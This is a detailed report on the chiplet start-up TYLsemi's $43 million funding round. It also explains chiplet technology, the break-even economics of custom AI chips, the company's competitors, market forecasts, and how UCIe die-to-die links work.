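# TYLsemi's $43 million launch: building custom AI chips from ready-made chiplets

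## What TYLsemi announced and what the terms mean

TYLsemi (pronounced "Tile Semi") is a semiconductor start-up in San Jose, California. It plans to sell chiplets, small pieces of silicon that each do part of a processor's work, to companies that want their own AI processor. Customers who don't want to run the project themselves can hand TYLsemi most of the work, from detailed design to volume production. The company worked out of public view until 14 July 2026, when it announced it had raised $43 million.

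### The funding round

Matter Venture Partners, a venture capital firm, led the round, and Viola Ventures, GHOVC and Egis Technology took part. In its press release, TYLsemi (2026) also mentioned strategic investment from "leading companies across the global semiconductor and AI infrastructure ecosystem". A strategic investor is usually a company, such as a supplier or likely customer, that wants a business relationship as well as a return, so it would be useful to know who these investors are. Nellis reported for Reuters, in *TYLSemi raises $43 million to create building blocks of custom AI chips*, that TYLsemi did not name them.

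The company also gave no valuation, founding date or breakdown of what each investor put in. It called the round "early-stage" without specifying whether it was a seed round or a Series A, which would hint at how far along its backers think it is. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised TYLsemi, published a notice the same day with the same description and no further terms. Both texts call the round oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than TYLsemi accepted, but neither gives the amount offered. The release refers to "Tier-1 customer engagements", and an undated job advertisement, TYLsemi's *Program Management Lead*, claims "paying customers", but neither names a customer.

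SiliconANGLE's *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding* (2026) lists an investor called "Egisten". This appears to be a mistake for Egis Technology, the name used by the press release, the law firm and Reuters.

Egis, part of a Taiwanese chip-design group, may become a customer of TYLsemi as well as a backer. The group is developing Mobius100, a central processor for data centres, and in the July press release Egis Technology's chairman, Steve Lo, said he looked forward to exploring the use of TYLsemi's chiplets in its future platforms. His statement does not commit Egis to using them.

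Nikkei reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, was among the backers of a $300 million Matter Venture Partners fund for manufacturing start-ups. TYLsemi intends to produce its first chiplets with TSMC. Neither TYLsemi nor Matter has said which fund the July money came from, so it is unclear whether TSMC has an indirect stake in TYLsemi. Of the other two investors, Viola Ventures is an Israeli firm that backs young companies, according to Ynetnews' *Viola Ventures raises $250M in new capital*, and GHOVC is the venture firm of Shri Dodani, its founder and managing partner.

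TYLsemi appears to have announced nothing further between August and early December 2026. The closest related news is that Egis signed partnership and investment agreements on 22 October with SiPearl, a French processor designer, and that the two will jointly develop Mobius100. The summary in Design & Reuse's *Taiwan's Egis, France's SiPearl team up on chiplet CPU* describes a wider plan for a platform that combines specialised chips from different suppliers, the kind of product TYLsemi hopes to sell into, but does not mention TYLsemi.

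### The founders and the sale of Alphawave

Mohit Gupta, the chief executive, and Sunil Bhardwaj founded TYLsemi. Both came from Alphawave, a specialist in high-speed wired connections between chips, where they had worked in the custom silicon business, which designed chips to order for other companies.

Gupta has spent most of his career on IP (intellectual property), the industry's term for ready-made circuit designs that one company licenses to another for use in its chips. SiFive, which designs processors around RISC-V, a free and open instruction set, hired him from Rambus as vice president for its IP business. At Rambus he was senior director of product marketing for a portfolio that included SerDes, the circuits that send data at high speed over a few wires and recover it at the other end. SiFive's announcement (2018) also listed earlier jobs at STMicroelectronics, Infineon and the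 chip-design firm Open-Silicon. According to Alphawave Semi, Gupta joined the company in September 2022, when it bought SiFive's OpenFive unit, and rose to run both its IP and its custom silicon businesses.

Bhardwaj adds experience in getting chips made and shipped to his co-founder's knowledge of the circuits TYLsemi wants to sell. According to The Org's directory profile, *Sunil Bhardwaj*, he started at Cypress Semiconductor in 2001 and joined Rambus in 2010, where he managed relations with foundries (the companies that manufacture chips) and later ran operations. He moved to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, in 2019. In 2022 he briefly held an operations post at SiFive and then became Alphawave's vice president of operations for custom silicon.

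The press release credits the pair collectively with leading teams at Alphawave, SiFive, Cadence and Rambus, which is fair, though their careers differed. Only Bhardwaj seems to have worked at Cadence, where his post covered sales and customer engineering. SiliconANGLE describes both men as former "senior engineers" at companies including SiFive and Cadence, which doesn't fit the records well because they were managers and executives by then.

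SiliconANGLE also describes Alphawave imprecisely, as a British start-up that Qualcomm acquired "last summer". Alphawave had shares on the London Stock Exchange, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's notice *Qualcomm Completes Acquisition of Alphawave Semi*. It had headquarters in both London and Toronto. The deal only began in summer 2025. Qualcomm (2025) announced on 9 June that it had agreed to buy the company at an enterprise value, which includes debt as well as shares, of about $2.4 billion. The purchase closed about a quarter ahead of schedule, and Converge Digest's *Qualcomm Completes Alphawave Semi Acquisition, Accelerates Data Center Push* (2025) reported the completion on 18 December 2025.

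Nellis wrote that the founders started TYLsemi less than a year after Qualcomm's purchase, which could be dated from its June announcement or its completion. Counting from the completion, this must be true, because TYLsemi launched publicly within seven months. Counting from the announcement, the company could have begun in the second half of 2025. Either way, it was very young in July 2026.

### Dies, chiplets and packages

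Chip-making starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A foundry builds the same circuit on it many times in a grid, then cuts the disc apart. Each piece is a die. A bare die is fragile, and its electrical contacts are too small and too close together for an ordinary circuit board, so it goes into a package, a housing that protects the silicon, spreads out its contacts, brings in power and helps carry heat away. People use "chip" for both the bare die and the finished part, which becomes confusing when one package holds several dies.

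A monolithic chip has all its functions on a single die, so the circuits that do the arithmetic share one piece of silicon with those that move data in and out. SiliconANGLE describes such processors as "printed on a single silicon wafer", but that doesn't distinguish them from processors built from chiplets, because every die comes from a wafer and a wafer normally yields many dies. Engineers also often use the term more loosely, calling an AI processor monolithic if all its logic is on one die, even though these processors generally also have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the main die in the same package.

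A chiplet is a die that does part of a chip's work and is designed to be joined to other dies in one package. It needs circuits along its edge for exchanging data with neighbouring dies, which need matching circuits. If different companies make the dies, they have to agree on the connection beforehand, and Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for it. The package must carry very dense wiring between the dies as well as connect them to the outside world. Advanced packaging is the general name for the methods that do this. The press coverage of TYLsemi uses "2.5D" for dies that sit side by side on a shared layer of fine wiring and "3D" for dies in a stack.

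In a chiplet-based AI processor, the compute die does the calculations and sets one company's chip apart from another's. Other dies, such as the I/O chiplets that carry data into and out of the package, do more routine work. TYLsemi wants to supply these routine dies. Gupta told SiliconANGLE that customers put their own ideas into the main compute die, or into a "fabric" die that routes data between processors, and can buy the rest.

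A custom AI chip is an AI processor designed for one company's own workloads. Well-known examples are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium, whereas Nvidia sells general AI chips that anyone can buy. Custom AI chips are also called "custom silicon" or "XPUs", where the X stands for any type of processor, and TYLsemi uses both terms. In the press release, Gupta said, without citing a source, that the market for AI accelerators, both custom and general, was on track to reach $604 billion by 2033, with custom chips growing fastest.

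"Custom" and "chiplet-based" are separate properties, though accounts of the launch tend to treat them as one. A custom chip can be monolithic, meaning it is made as a single die, and companies that sell the same chips to any buyer also combine several dies in a package. Tom's Hardware's *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding* gives AMD and Nvidia as examples of such companies. TYLsemi's business depends on customers wanting chips that are both custom and chiplet-based.

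### Who does what

Gupta gave Tom's Hardware the example of a customer who arrives with a matrix-multiplication engine, a circuit for the kind of arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. The customer's engineers have written it as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through the logic from one clock tick to the next but doesn't specify where each transistor and wire should go on the silicon.

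Working that out is called physical design. A large die has billions of transistors, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software from vendors such as Synopsys and Cadence, the two named in TYLsemi's job advertisement. The engineers may also license IP for standard functions and place it on the die with the customer's own circuits. When the layout is complete and has passed its checks, they send it to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

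The foundry manufactures the wafers. TYLsemi will at first use only TSMC's manufacturing and packaging processes. A packager then mounts the dies, connects them and seals the result. Specialists such as ASE and Amkor, known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies), do this work, but TSMC and Intel also package chips. Testing happens at more than one stage. In a package with several dies, each die is worth testing before assembly, because one bad die can make the good ones packaged with it unusable.

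A chip's "designer" can be more than one company. The customer may design only the compute architecture and pay a second company to do the physical design and deal with the foundry. Meta, for instance, works with Broadcom on its custom chips. TYLsemi proposes to take on the second company's role for customers who want it. Its press release calls this "supply-chain ownership", meaning that TYLsemi would be responsible for managing the foundry, the packager and the testing but would not own the factories.

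TYLsemi's other business, selling chiplets, resembles the IP trade that Gupta comes from, except that the customer buys finished silicon instead of a design. An IP buyer has to build the design into its own die, on a particular manufacturing process, and then find out whether it works. A chiplet should already have been tested by the supplier, so the buyer only has to connect it to everything else in the package.

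### The four offerings

TYLsemi launched with four names:

- **TYL.IO** is a family of I/O chiplets for PCIe, the usual link between a server's processor and its other devices, and for ESUN and UALink, two newer standards for linking AI processors to one another.
- **TYL.Power** is an integrated voltage regulator (IVR), a chiplet that converts incoming power inside the package to the low voltage the compute die needs.
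- **TYL.Mem** is a planned family of chiplets for connecting memory, with no published specifications.
- **TYL.Forge** is the design and delivery service, in which TYLsemi turns a customer's architecture, RTL or existing compute die into a finished chip built around its own chiplets.

TYLsemi calls the chiplet portfolio "production-ready", though it promises qualified customers the first samples of TYL.IO and TYL.Power only in 2027. It was already looking for lead customers for TYL.Forge in July 2026.

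The phrase "standards-based" appears throughout the announcement and distinguishes TYLsemi from larger rivals. Broadcom and Marvell have proprietary technology for high-speed links between chips, which customers can get only by developing a custom chip with them, as Nellis explained. TYLsemi says its chiplets will follow open standards so that customers can combine them with parts from other suppliers. Gupta told Reuters that proprietary lock-in is "a short-term game."

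TYLsemi's main claim is that its approach cuts the time and cost of developing a custom AI chip by up to 50%, "from architecture to high-volume manufacturing". Gupta attributes the cost saving to reuse, because the customer doesn't pay to develop and check the same connections and power circuits for every new chip. SiliconANGLE reports that the cost falls by "almost 50%" and the work takes less than half the time, but later in the same article it gives the cost saving as "50%+". The wording in TYLsemi's own release is the most cautious, since "up to" makes 50% the maximum.

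## Deciding whether to build a custom chip, and with whom

TYLsemi's promise to halve development costs matters much more to a company that needs 20,000 chips than to one that needs two million, because development adds little to the cost of each chip when it is spread over millions. A buyer therefore has to estimate how many chips it will use before choosing a supplier.

### When a custom chip pays for itself

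A company that designs its own chip spends heavily before it has anything to install. Its fixed development cost, which covers engineering, design software, licensed IP and preparation for manufacturing, is the same whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. In return, it saves money on each accelerator it no longer has to buy. The project breaks even when the number of bought accelerators it replaces reaches

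*N* = *F* / (*P* − *C*)

*F* is the fixed development cost, *P* is the price of one bought accelerator, and *C* is the cost of producing enough custom silicon to do the same work. If it takes two custom chips to match one bought accelerator, *C* is the cost of both. *P* and *C* also include the electricity the chips use over their working lives, because a custom chip that is no cheaper to make can still save money by using less power.

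Synopsys (2026), the design-software vendor, estimates that designing one AI chip for an advanced manufacturing process can cost $500 million to $875 million. Typical designs need two or three tape-outs, and Synopsys puts the total at $1 billion to $2.5 billion. These figures come from an announcement about an event for start-ups and investors, so they are only good for rough estimates.

The saving is harder to estimate because large buyers negotiate prices in private. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, gave some figures on an earnings call in September. Millward (2026) reported in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Tan expects to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors to large AI customers over two years, which he linked to 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. That is roughly $11.7 billion per gigawatt. Tan also claimed that Jalapeno, OpenAI's first custom chip, can run the most advanced AI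 models at half the cost of a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of accelerator Nvidia sells.

If both figures are right, a gigawatt of custom chips costs $11.7 billion and replaces $23.3 billion of GPUs, saving $11.7 billion. Dividing Synopsys's $1 billion to $2.5 billion by that saving gives a break-even volume of about 0.09 to 0.21 gigawatts. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 57,000 to 143,000 chips.

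The break-even point depends heavily on the 50% saving, which is a seller's claim about one customer's workload. With a saving of 10%, break-even rises to between 0.8 and 1.9 gigawatts. Tan's $350 billion also includes networking chips. Broadcom may recover part of the development cost through the price of each chip, in which case this calculation counts that part twice.

Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt of custom chips when it announced an expanded partnership with Broadcom. That volume is well past break-even if the saving is 50%, but breaking even is doubtful at 10%, especially as the partnership covers several generations of chip, each with its own development cost.

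Smaller buyers may find it easier to rearrange the formula to calculate how much each chip has to save, which is *F* divided by *N*. The table includes a much cheaper project for comparison. SEMIFIVE, a South Korean contract chip designer, announced a $52 million deal in October 2026 to develop an AI accelerator for an American chip company, according to Design & Reuse's *SEMIFIVE Secures USD 52 Million AI Accelerator Contract with U.S. Fabless Company*.

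| Chips needed | Saving per chip if *F* is $52m | If *F* is $500m | If *F* is $1bn | If *F* is $2.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,200 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| 50,000 | $1,040 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 100,000 | $520 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $52 | $500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |

A company that needs 10,000 chips and faces a $1 billion bill would have to save $100,000 on each chip, which is probably more than the accelerator it would otherwise buy costs. If the bill were $52 million, it would need to save only $5,200 on each. But SEMIFIVE's project is probably simpler than the ones Synopsys had in mind, because it uses LPDDR6, a low-power memory, while most large AI processors use HBM. The customer may also have other bills to pay before production starts.

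### Costs the formula leaves out

Software is the main omission. AI developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a new chip needs its own compiler and libraries before it can run the same models well. If we also assume a team of 100 engineers at $400,000 a year each, software would cost $200 million over five years. That would add a fifth to the cost of a $1 billion project, but it is almost four times the value of the SEMIFIVE contract. SEMIFIVE's price includes some software development, though the company hasn't specified how much.

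The burden also depends on who will use the chip. Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which run very large data centres, can tune their software for a handful of their own models. But a company that sells accelerators to others has to support whatever code its customers bring.

A custom chip also involves a long wait. SEMIFIVE and its customer plan to tape out in the first half of 2027 and start mass production in 2028, at least 15 months after they announced the contract. Faraj Aalaei, founder of the chip-design start-up Cognichip, told theCUBE that complex chips take five years or more to reach production. He has reason to stress the delay because he sells a faster method, but even SEMIFIVE's schedule is long by the standards of AI. Omdia (2025), a research firm, described a shift towards smaller, specialised models and steady gains in efficiency. A company that designed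 its chip around one very large model might no longer run that model by the time the chip arrives.

The accelerators a company could buy also improve while it develops its own chip. Tan said that Jalapeno outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell but is "comparable" to its newer Vera Rubin when running OpenAI's workloads. The *P* in the formula should therefore be the price of whatever is on sale when the custom chip is ready, adjusted for its performance, because using today's price will usually make the custom chip look better than it is.

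A buyer can adjust the break-even volume for delay and risk. If it spends the money two years before production and its cost of capital is 10% a year, *F* rises by 21%. If the chip has only a 70% chance of arriving in a useful form, the expected saving falls by 30%, which raises the break-even volume by 43%. Together, the two adjustments raise the break-even volume by about 73%. Even a chip that arrives on time saves nothing until it is running, and Tan warned that memory shortages and unfinished data-centre buildings can delay deployment.

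A company can limit the risk by designing chips only for work that is unlikely to change much and buying accelerators for the rest. Meta also uses a mix of accelerators, but the reasons it gives are performance and cost. Its "portfolio approach" matches each workload to the accelerator with the best combination of the two.

### What each route supplies

Buyers have at least seven ways to get an accelerator, and they differ mainly in how much of the work stays with the customer.

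| Route | What the supplier provides | What the customer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators from Nvidia or AMD | Working hardware with established software | Adapts its models to a general-purpose chip |
| Full custom programme with Broadcom or Marvell | Joint chip design, fast links, packaging and networking | Sets the architecture, writes most of the software, secures memory |
| Contract design house such as SEMIFIVE | Detailed design, some software, packaging, testing and production | Provides performance requirements and specifications |
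| Processor design licensed from the start-up Oxmiq | A design for the compute circuits | Designs the rest of the chip and gets it made |
| AI-assisted design from the start-ups Architect Labs or Cognichip | Generated and checked RTL code | Sets requirements and arranges manufacturing |
| Nvidia's NVLink Fusion | Access to Nvidia's fast link between processors | Designs its own processor and accepts Nvidia's terms |
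| TYLsemi | Connectivity and power chiplets, plus design and production management through TYL.Forge | Designs the compute die's architecture and writes the software |

Even the full custom programme leaves some work to the customer. Broadcom works with Meta on chip design, advanced packaging and networking, but it doesn't supply memory to its customers, according to Millward. This is a serious gap during a memory shortage.

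SEMIFIVE starts earlier in the process than most contract designers. In a conventional "turnkey" project, the customer finishes the chip design and hands over the implementation and manufacturing. In what SEMIFIVE calls "Spec Hand-off", the customer provides only a specification. This suits a company without a chip team, but it must trust SEMIFIVE with decisions that may determine how well the chip performs. The contract is SEMIFIVE's first of this kind in North America and its largest ever, worth more than 40% of its orders in 2025, but the company has experience with very large dies, of up to 800 square millimetres.

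This deal also weakens one of TYLsemi's arguments. Gupta told SiliconANGLE that design-software vendors, IP providers and design services firms each offer part of the solution, so customers have to "manage the integration risks themselves". But SEMIFIVE has agreed to take on packaging, testing and mass production, which are much of what Gupta says is missing. The narrower difference is that TYLsemi wants to sell finished chiplets that several customers can share, whereas SEMIFIVE develops a chip for each customer.

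Oxmiq, founded by the chip architect Raja Koduri, designs the part of the processor that TYLsemi does not. Its OxCore design combines a GPU engine compatible with CUDA, an engine for neural-network arithmetic and a third that coordinates the work. Dina (2026), in *Raja Koduri's Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*, compares Oxmiq's licensing model to that of Arm, whose processor designs other companies build into their chips. If the CUDA compatibility works well, licensing OxCore would reduce software costs as well as design costs. A company could license OxCore for its compute die and buy the surrounding chiplets from TYLsemi, though its chip would then differ less from those of other Oxmiq customers.

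Architect Labs, which raised $24 million in June 2026, wants to spare customers even more of the work. It is building an AI system to design and check a chip from end to end, so that a customer only has to bring its workload. Dina (2026), in *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*, reports that the company calls this a "designless" chip industry, by analogy with "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factories.

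Cognichip already has a product, the Artificial Chip Intelligence system it launched in September. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* describes how it works. The system reads a specification, proposes several architectures, writes RTL for them and estimates their power use, performance and area. It also tests the logic and repairs faults. Engineers set the requirements and choose among the alternatives. Cognichip has trained the system on more than ten million examples, some synthetic, and Aalaei claims it can shorten the design cycle by a factor of ten.

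AI-assisted design could lower *F* for everyone, including TYLsemi's customers, who still have to design the compute die. It could also make TYLsemi's chiplets less valuable if generating a new connection circuit becomes nearly as easy as buying one. That seems less likely for SerDes and voltage regulators than for ordinary logic, because they depend on analogue behaviour that engineers have to measure in real silicon, and AI can't remove the months a foundry needs to make that silicon.

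NVLink Fusion, which Nvidia announced in May 2025, is for customers who want their own processor but still want to use Nvidia's systems. It lets other companies connect custom processors to NVLink, the high-speed link between Nvidia's GPUs. Marvell was among the first design partners, so a customer could combine NVLink Fusion with a custom chip programme. The customer gets a link that already works at large scale, but becomes dependent on Nvidia, which many custom-chip buyers are trying to rely on less.

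### Broadcom's and Marvell's custom business

Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the three months to 2 August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. According to Millward, custom accelerators accounted for 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion, and networking chips for the rest. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the following quarter.

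Broadcom's main custom-chip customers are Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Futurum Research's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* (2026) reports that Broadcom expects to ship tens of billions of dollars' worth of processors to Google each year. Anthropic wants 5 gigawatts of chips next year and another 10 the year after, and OpenAI wants more than 5 gigawatts in Broadcom's 2028 financial year. At least some of Anthropic's orders are for Google's chips, so these are not four separate chip designs. Broadcom has arranged financing for these orders with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and the first $35 billion closed in June.

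Marvell is much smaller. EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026) reports revenue growth of 51.9% for the quarter that ended on 31 October. Chinese financial news site 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026) gives data-centre revenue of $2.65 billion, or 84% of the total. That figure also includes network switches, storage and optical links, so it is only an upper limit on Marvell's custom-chip revenue.

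Google works with both companies. In August Marvell announced an expanded custom-chip deal that includes a warrant giving Google the right to buy up to 7% of Marvell's shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell Technology Q2 2027* (2026). The warrant depends on revenue milestones, so presumably the more Google buys from Marvell, the larger the stake it can acquire.

### The argument over lock-in

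Broadcom and Marvell provide their fast links only with chips they help develop, so a customer that takes its next chip elsewhere has to replace those links, test the new ones and perhaps change how its servers connect. The harder it is to switch, the more the current supplier can charge for the next generation. Gupta told Nellis that a supplier in this position can "squeeze" its customers, which he considers unhealthy for the market.

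Broadcom's profits partly support this. Its operating income was 68% of revenue in the August quarter, excluding share-based pay and some acquisition costs. But that figure includes a large software business, and Millward reports that custom accelerators have lower margins than some of Broadcom's other products. Marvell's operating margin on a similar measure was 37.5%. Neither company's accounts show how much of its profit comes from customers who would leave if they could.

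Google already divides its work between both suppliers. Few other companies buy enough chips to pay for two development programmes, so lock-in is probably a bigger problem for the smaller customers TYLsemi hopes to attract. Gupta told Tom's Hardware that customers increasingly want several sources of supply rather than "a single point of failure".

The closed technology is also only part of what the incumbents sell. Broadcom's Tomahawk network switches use Ethernet, an open standard, and customers have used them to connect both custom chips and GPUs. Marvell is expanding its connection business and agreed on 1 November to buy Lumentum, which makes lasers and other parts for optical links. Marvell hopes to close the deal by the end of 2027.

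TYLsemi's use of open standards wouldn't completely remove the problem, because a customer can replace a TYLsemi chiplet only if another company makes one with the same function and a compatible physical layout. A customer that uses TYL.Forge also entrusts TYLsemi with design and production, so it depends on TYLsemi in the same way it would depend on Broadcom.

The incumbents also have a good case. They have shipped custom chips in very large numbers, so a new customer can judge them by chips already running in data centres. They can tune the link, the package and the network together, while an open standard has to suit dies from many companies. And if an assembled package fails, a single supplier has fewer ways to blame someone else. TYLsemi offers single responsibility through TYL.Forge, but the promise is worth less from a company that has raised $43 million, because a failed tape-out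 on a $1 billion project could cost more than it has. Broadcom had $24 billion in cash at the end of its August quarter and spent $2.9 billion on research and development during it.

Broadcom's customers are planning purchases into 2028, and Meta has signed up for several generations of chip. Tan sat on Meta's board for two years and moved to an advisory role as the partnership grew. The length of these relationships is hard to reconcile with Gupta's description of lock-in as "a short-term game." Open standards may eventually prevail, but TYLsemi needs customers well before then.

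### How large the market is

Other forecasts vary so widely that it is easy to find one above or below Gupta's unsourced $604 billion for 2033.

The forecasts differ partly because they count different products. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) covers AI processors as well as accelerators, while the Dell'Oro Group forecast in insideHPC's *Study* (2025) covers data-centre accelerators, both custom chips and GPUs that anyone can buy. Omdia includes FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) and central processors with built-in AI circuits. TechIntelPro gives 2030 as the year for Omdia's estimate. The broadest figure, which Synopsys quotes from Futurum, covers all AI semiconductors. Grand View Research's *AI Accelerator Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* has the lowest estimate for 2033.

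The date of a forecast matters just as much. TechInsights' *Data Center AI Processor Chips and Accelerators*, from early 2025, gives little more than half the figure the firm published in January 2026. Omdia's lower forecast, in Evertiq's *AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029*, is undated but seems older than Omdia's other one, because it puts the market at only $78 billion in the year of publication.

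| Forecast | Size and year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta, July 2026 | $604bn in 2033 | AI accelerators, custom and general |
| Futurum, quoted by Synopsys in May 2026 | $1.2tn in 2030 | All AI semiconductors |
| TechInsights, January 2026 | Over $800bn in 2030 | AI central processors and accelerators |
| TechInsights, early 2025 | $457bn in 2030 | Data-centre AI processors and accelerators |
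| Dell'Oro, August 2025 | $446bn in 2029 | Data-centre accelerators, bought and custom |
| Omdia, August 2025 | $286bn in 2030 | GPUs, other AI chips, FPGAs, some central processors |
| Omdia, undated | $151bn in 2029 | GPUs and other AI chips in data centres |
| Grand View Research | $257bn in 2033 | AI accelerators |

The low forecasts now look badly out of date. TechInsights estimated 2025 sales at $220 billion, more than Omdia's undated forecast for 2029. Grand View Research's forecast started from a 2024 market of $25.6 billion, and Broadcom sold about two thirds of that amount in AI chips in a single quarter of 2026. Premanathan, in *Generative AI and custom silicon*, cites a Deloitte forecast of nearly $500 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. If Deloitte and Gupta are counting roughly the same things, Gupta's figure implies growth of less than 3% a year until 2033. His total is more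 likely too low than too high.

But most of that money will never be available to TYLsemi. In TechInsights' early 2025 forecast, GPUs accounted for $342 billion of the $457 billion and central processors for $12 billion, which left about $103 billion for custom and other accelerators. Much of this will go to companies already working with Broadcom or Marvell. The price of an accelerator can also include its memory, which TYLsemi doesn't make. A forecast for connectivity and power chiplets sold to outside customers would be more useful, but TYLsemi hasn't published one.

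### Whether anyone else wants one

Gupta's forecast, quoted in full in Silicon Semiconductor's *TYLsemi raises 43 million*, describes the fastest-growing segment as custom chips "built for specific hyperscaler workloads". TechInsights also expects most of the demand for custom accelerators to come from hyperscalers and cloud providers. But Zvika Orron of Viola Ventures, which invested in TYLsemi, told SiliconANGLE that the company can also serve "much smaller, emerging AI companies".

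Tan sees OpenAI and Anthropic becoming hyperscalers "in their own right", because they want their own computing capacity and chips suited to their models. They also buy at a scale that few other companies could approach. He therefore concludes that demand is not spreading, even though neither company started out operating large data centres.

SEMIFIVE's customer is better evidence of demand from smaller companies. It is paying $52 million for a custom design and will presumably need more money for production. However, it is a chip company that intends to sell the accelerator to hyperscalers and cloud providers, so its success still depends on the same few buyers. Egis, which may use TYLsemi's chiplets in its own processor platforms, is also a chip company.

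No bank, hospital group or similar company with steady AI workloads has publicly ordered a chip from TYLsemi. The break-even table shows why such a buyer might hesitate. Even if TYLsemi halved the cost of a $1 billion project, a buyer of 10,000 chips would still need to save $50,000 on each to break even. Smaller buyers will order custom chips only if the whole project costs tens of millions of dollars, as SEMIFIVE's contract suggests some can, and if they can run their software on the chips without hiring a large team. Until then, TYLsemi's most likely customers are other chip companies and hyperscalers that want an alternative to Broadcom and Marvell.

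## Dividing the chip and connecting its parts

A customer that goes ahead has to decide early whether to use a monolithic chip or several dies and, if several, what to put on each. Every boundary between two dies needs a link, which takes up silicon, uses power and adds delay. Designers therefore look for places to divide the chip where little data has to cross and both sides benefit from being separate.

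### Reasons to divide

A lithography machine projects the circuit's pattern onto the wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle a standard machine can print is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, which engineers call the reticle limit. The newest "high-NA" machines print finer detail but cover only half that area at once. Many AI accelerators are already close to the standard limit, as Tom's Hardware notes, so designers who want to add circuits have to put them on another die.

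A die that fits within the limit can still be worth dividing. Signals have to cross it before the clock tick at which they are needed. Engineers rework the layout until they all do, a job called timing closure. Gupta said he had worked on an accelerator as large as the reticle limit, and that the final 1% of the job can take a disproportionate share of the effort. A large die is also more likely to contain a defect, which raises the cost of each working die.

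Another reason is that some circuits gain much less than others from a newer manufacturing process. Names such as 3nm and 2nm refer to generations of process, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Each generation packs more logic into a square millimetre, but I/O circuits shrink less. A SerDes must send a strong enough signal down a long wire outside the package, and it depends on analogue parts such as inductors and capacitors, which don't shrink along with transistors. A company that moves its SerDes to a newer process therefore pays more per square millimetre for nearly the same area, and has to redesign and test the circuit.

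In Gupta's example, the compute die moves to 2nm or to A14, the TSMC process after 2nm, while the high-speed I/O stays on 3nm. Power circuits can use an even older process. The reasoning is sound, but the saving depends on how much less I/O circuits shrink than compute circuits, and he didn't give figures for that.

Dividing a chip into separate dies lets a designer keep heat-sensitive parts away from the hottest circuits, but dies that sit side by side still warm each other. Das Sharma, an Intel engineer who chairs the consortium that publishes the UCIe standard, points out in *UCIe 3.0 Specification* that chiplets from different suppliers have different temperature limits and sensors of differing accuracy. Version 3.0 provides a shared wire on which any chiplet can signal that it is too hot, and all the chiplets in that part of the package then slow down. This protects the package, but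 a cheap I/O chiplet with a low temperature limit can slow down an expensive compute die.

### What each link costs

UCIe's published targets give a rough estimate of the die space and power needed to move a function off the compute die. A PCIe 7.0 connection with 32 lanes, the size TYLsemi plans for its first I/O chiplet, carries up to 512 gigabytes per second in each direction. At UCIe's top speed and with advanced packaging, a link for that traffic would take up about 0.4 millimetres of each die's edge and 0.6 square millimetres of its area, and would use about 4 watts, which are small amounts for a large AI processor.

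Splitting the compute circuits between two dies takes much more die space and power. If, for illustration, the two halves exchange 10 terabytes per second in each direction, the link needs 7.6 millimetres of edge and 12 square millimetres of area on each die, and uses 80 watts. The designer can lower these requirements by arranging the work so that each half mostly uses data it already holds.

The link's delay also matters more inside the compute circuits. To move data across the link, one die has to pack it and the other has to receive and check it, which takes several clock ticks. This adds relatively little to the delay of PCIe traffic, which already takes far longer to reach another device. But if a compute engine is split across two dies and its halves wait for each other's results thousands of times, the delays can add up to a lot of lost time.

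Dividing a chip can also increase the total amount of silicon. In an example TYLsemi gave Tom's Hardware, a 500 square millimetre compute die and four 100 square millimetre I/O chiplets replace a 700 square millimetre monolithic chip, bringing the total to 900 square millimetres. TYLsemi still expects the divided design to be cheaper, partly because the I/O chiplets use an older manufacturing process.

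Links inside a package are still far better than links between packages. Das Sharma (2023), in *SoC Construction Using UCIe*, gave them 20 times the I/O performance of off-package SerDes for a twentieth of the power. A designer who runs out of room on one die would therefore much rather add a second die to the package than a second package to the circuit board.

Gupta told Tom's Hardware that the right way to divide a chip depends on the architecture, the heat, the package and how several accelerators communicate. This limits how much TYLsemi can standardise, because it has to choose its chiplets' functions and sizes before it knows each customer's design.

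### How a UCIe link works

UCIe splits the job of moving data between dies into three layers. The **protocol layer** determines what the data means, for example that it is a request from one die to read a certain memory address on the other. It can use PCIe or CXL, a related standard that lets processors and other devices share memory. It also has a "streaming" mode for everything else, including a company's own protocols.

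The **die-to-die adapter** makes delivery reliable. It adds a short code, calculated from the data, to each block it sends. The adapter on the receiving die repeats the calculation and requests the block again if the results differ. The two adapters also agree on settings when the link starts up. If the link carries more than one protocol, they divide it among the protocols.

The **physical layer** spreads the data over many short wires, each carrying signals in one direction. At start-up it adjusts the timing and tests the connections, and on advanced packages it can replace a failed wire with a spare. A separate, slower channel called the sideband carries set-up and management messages.

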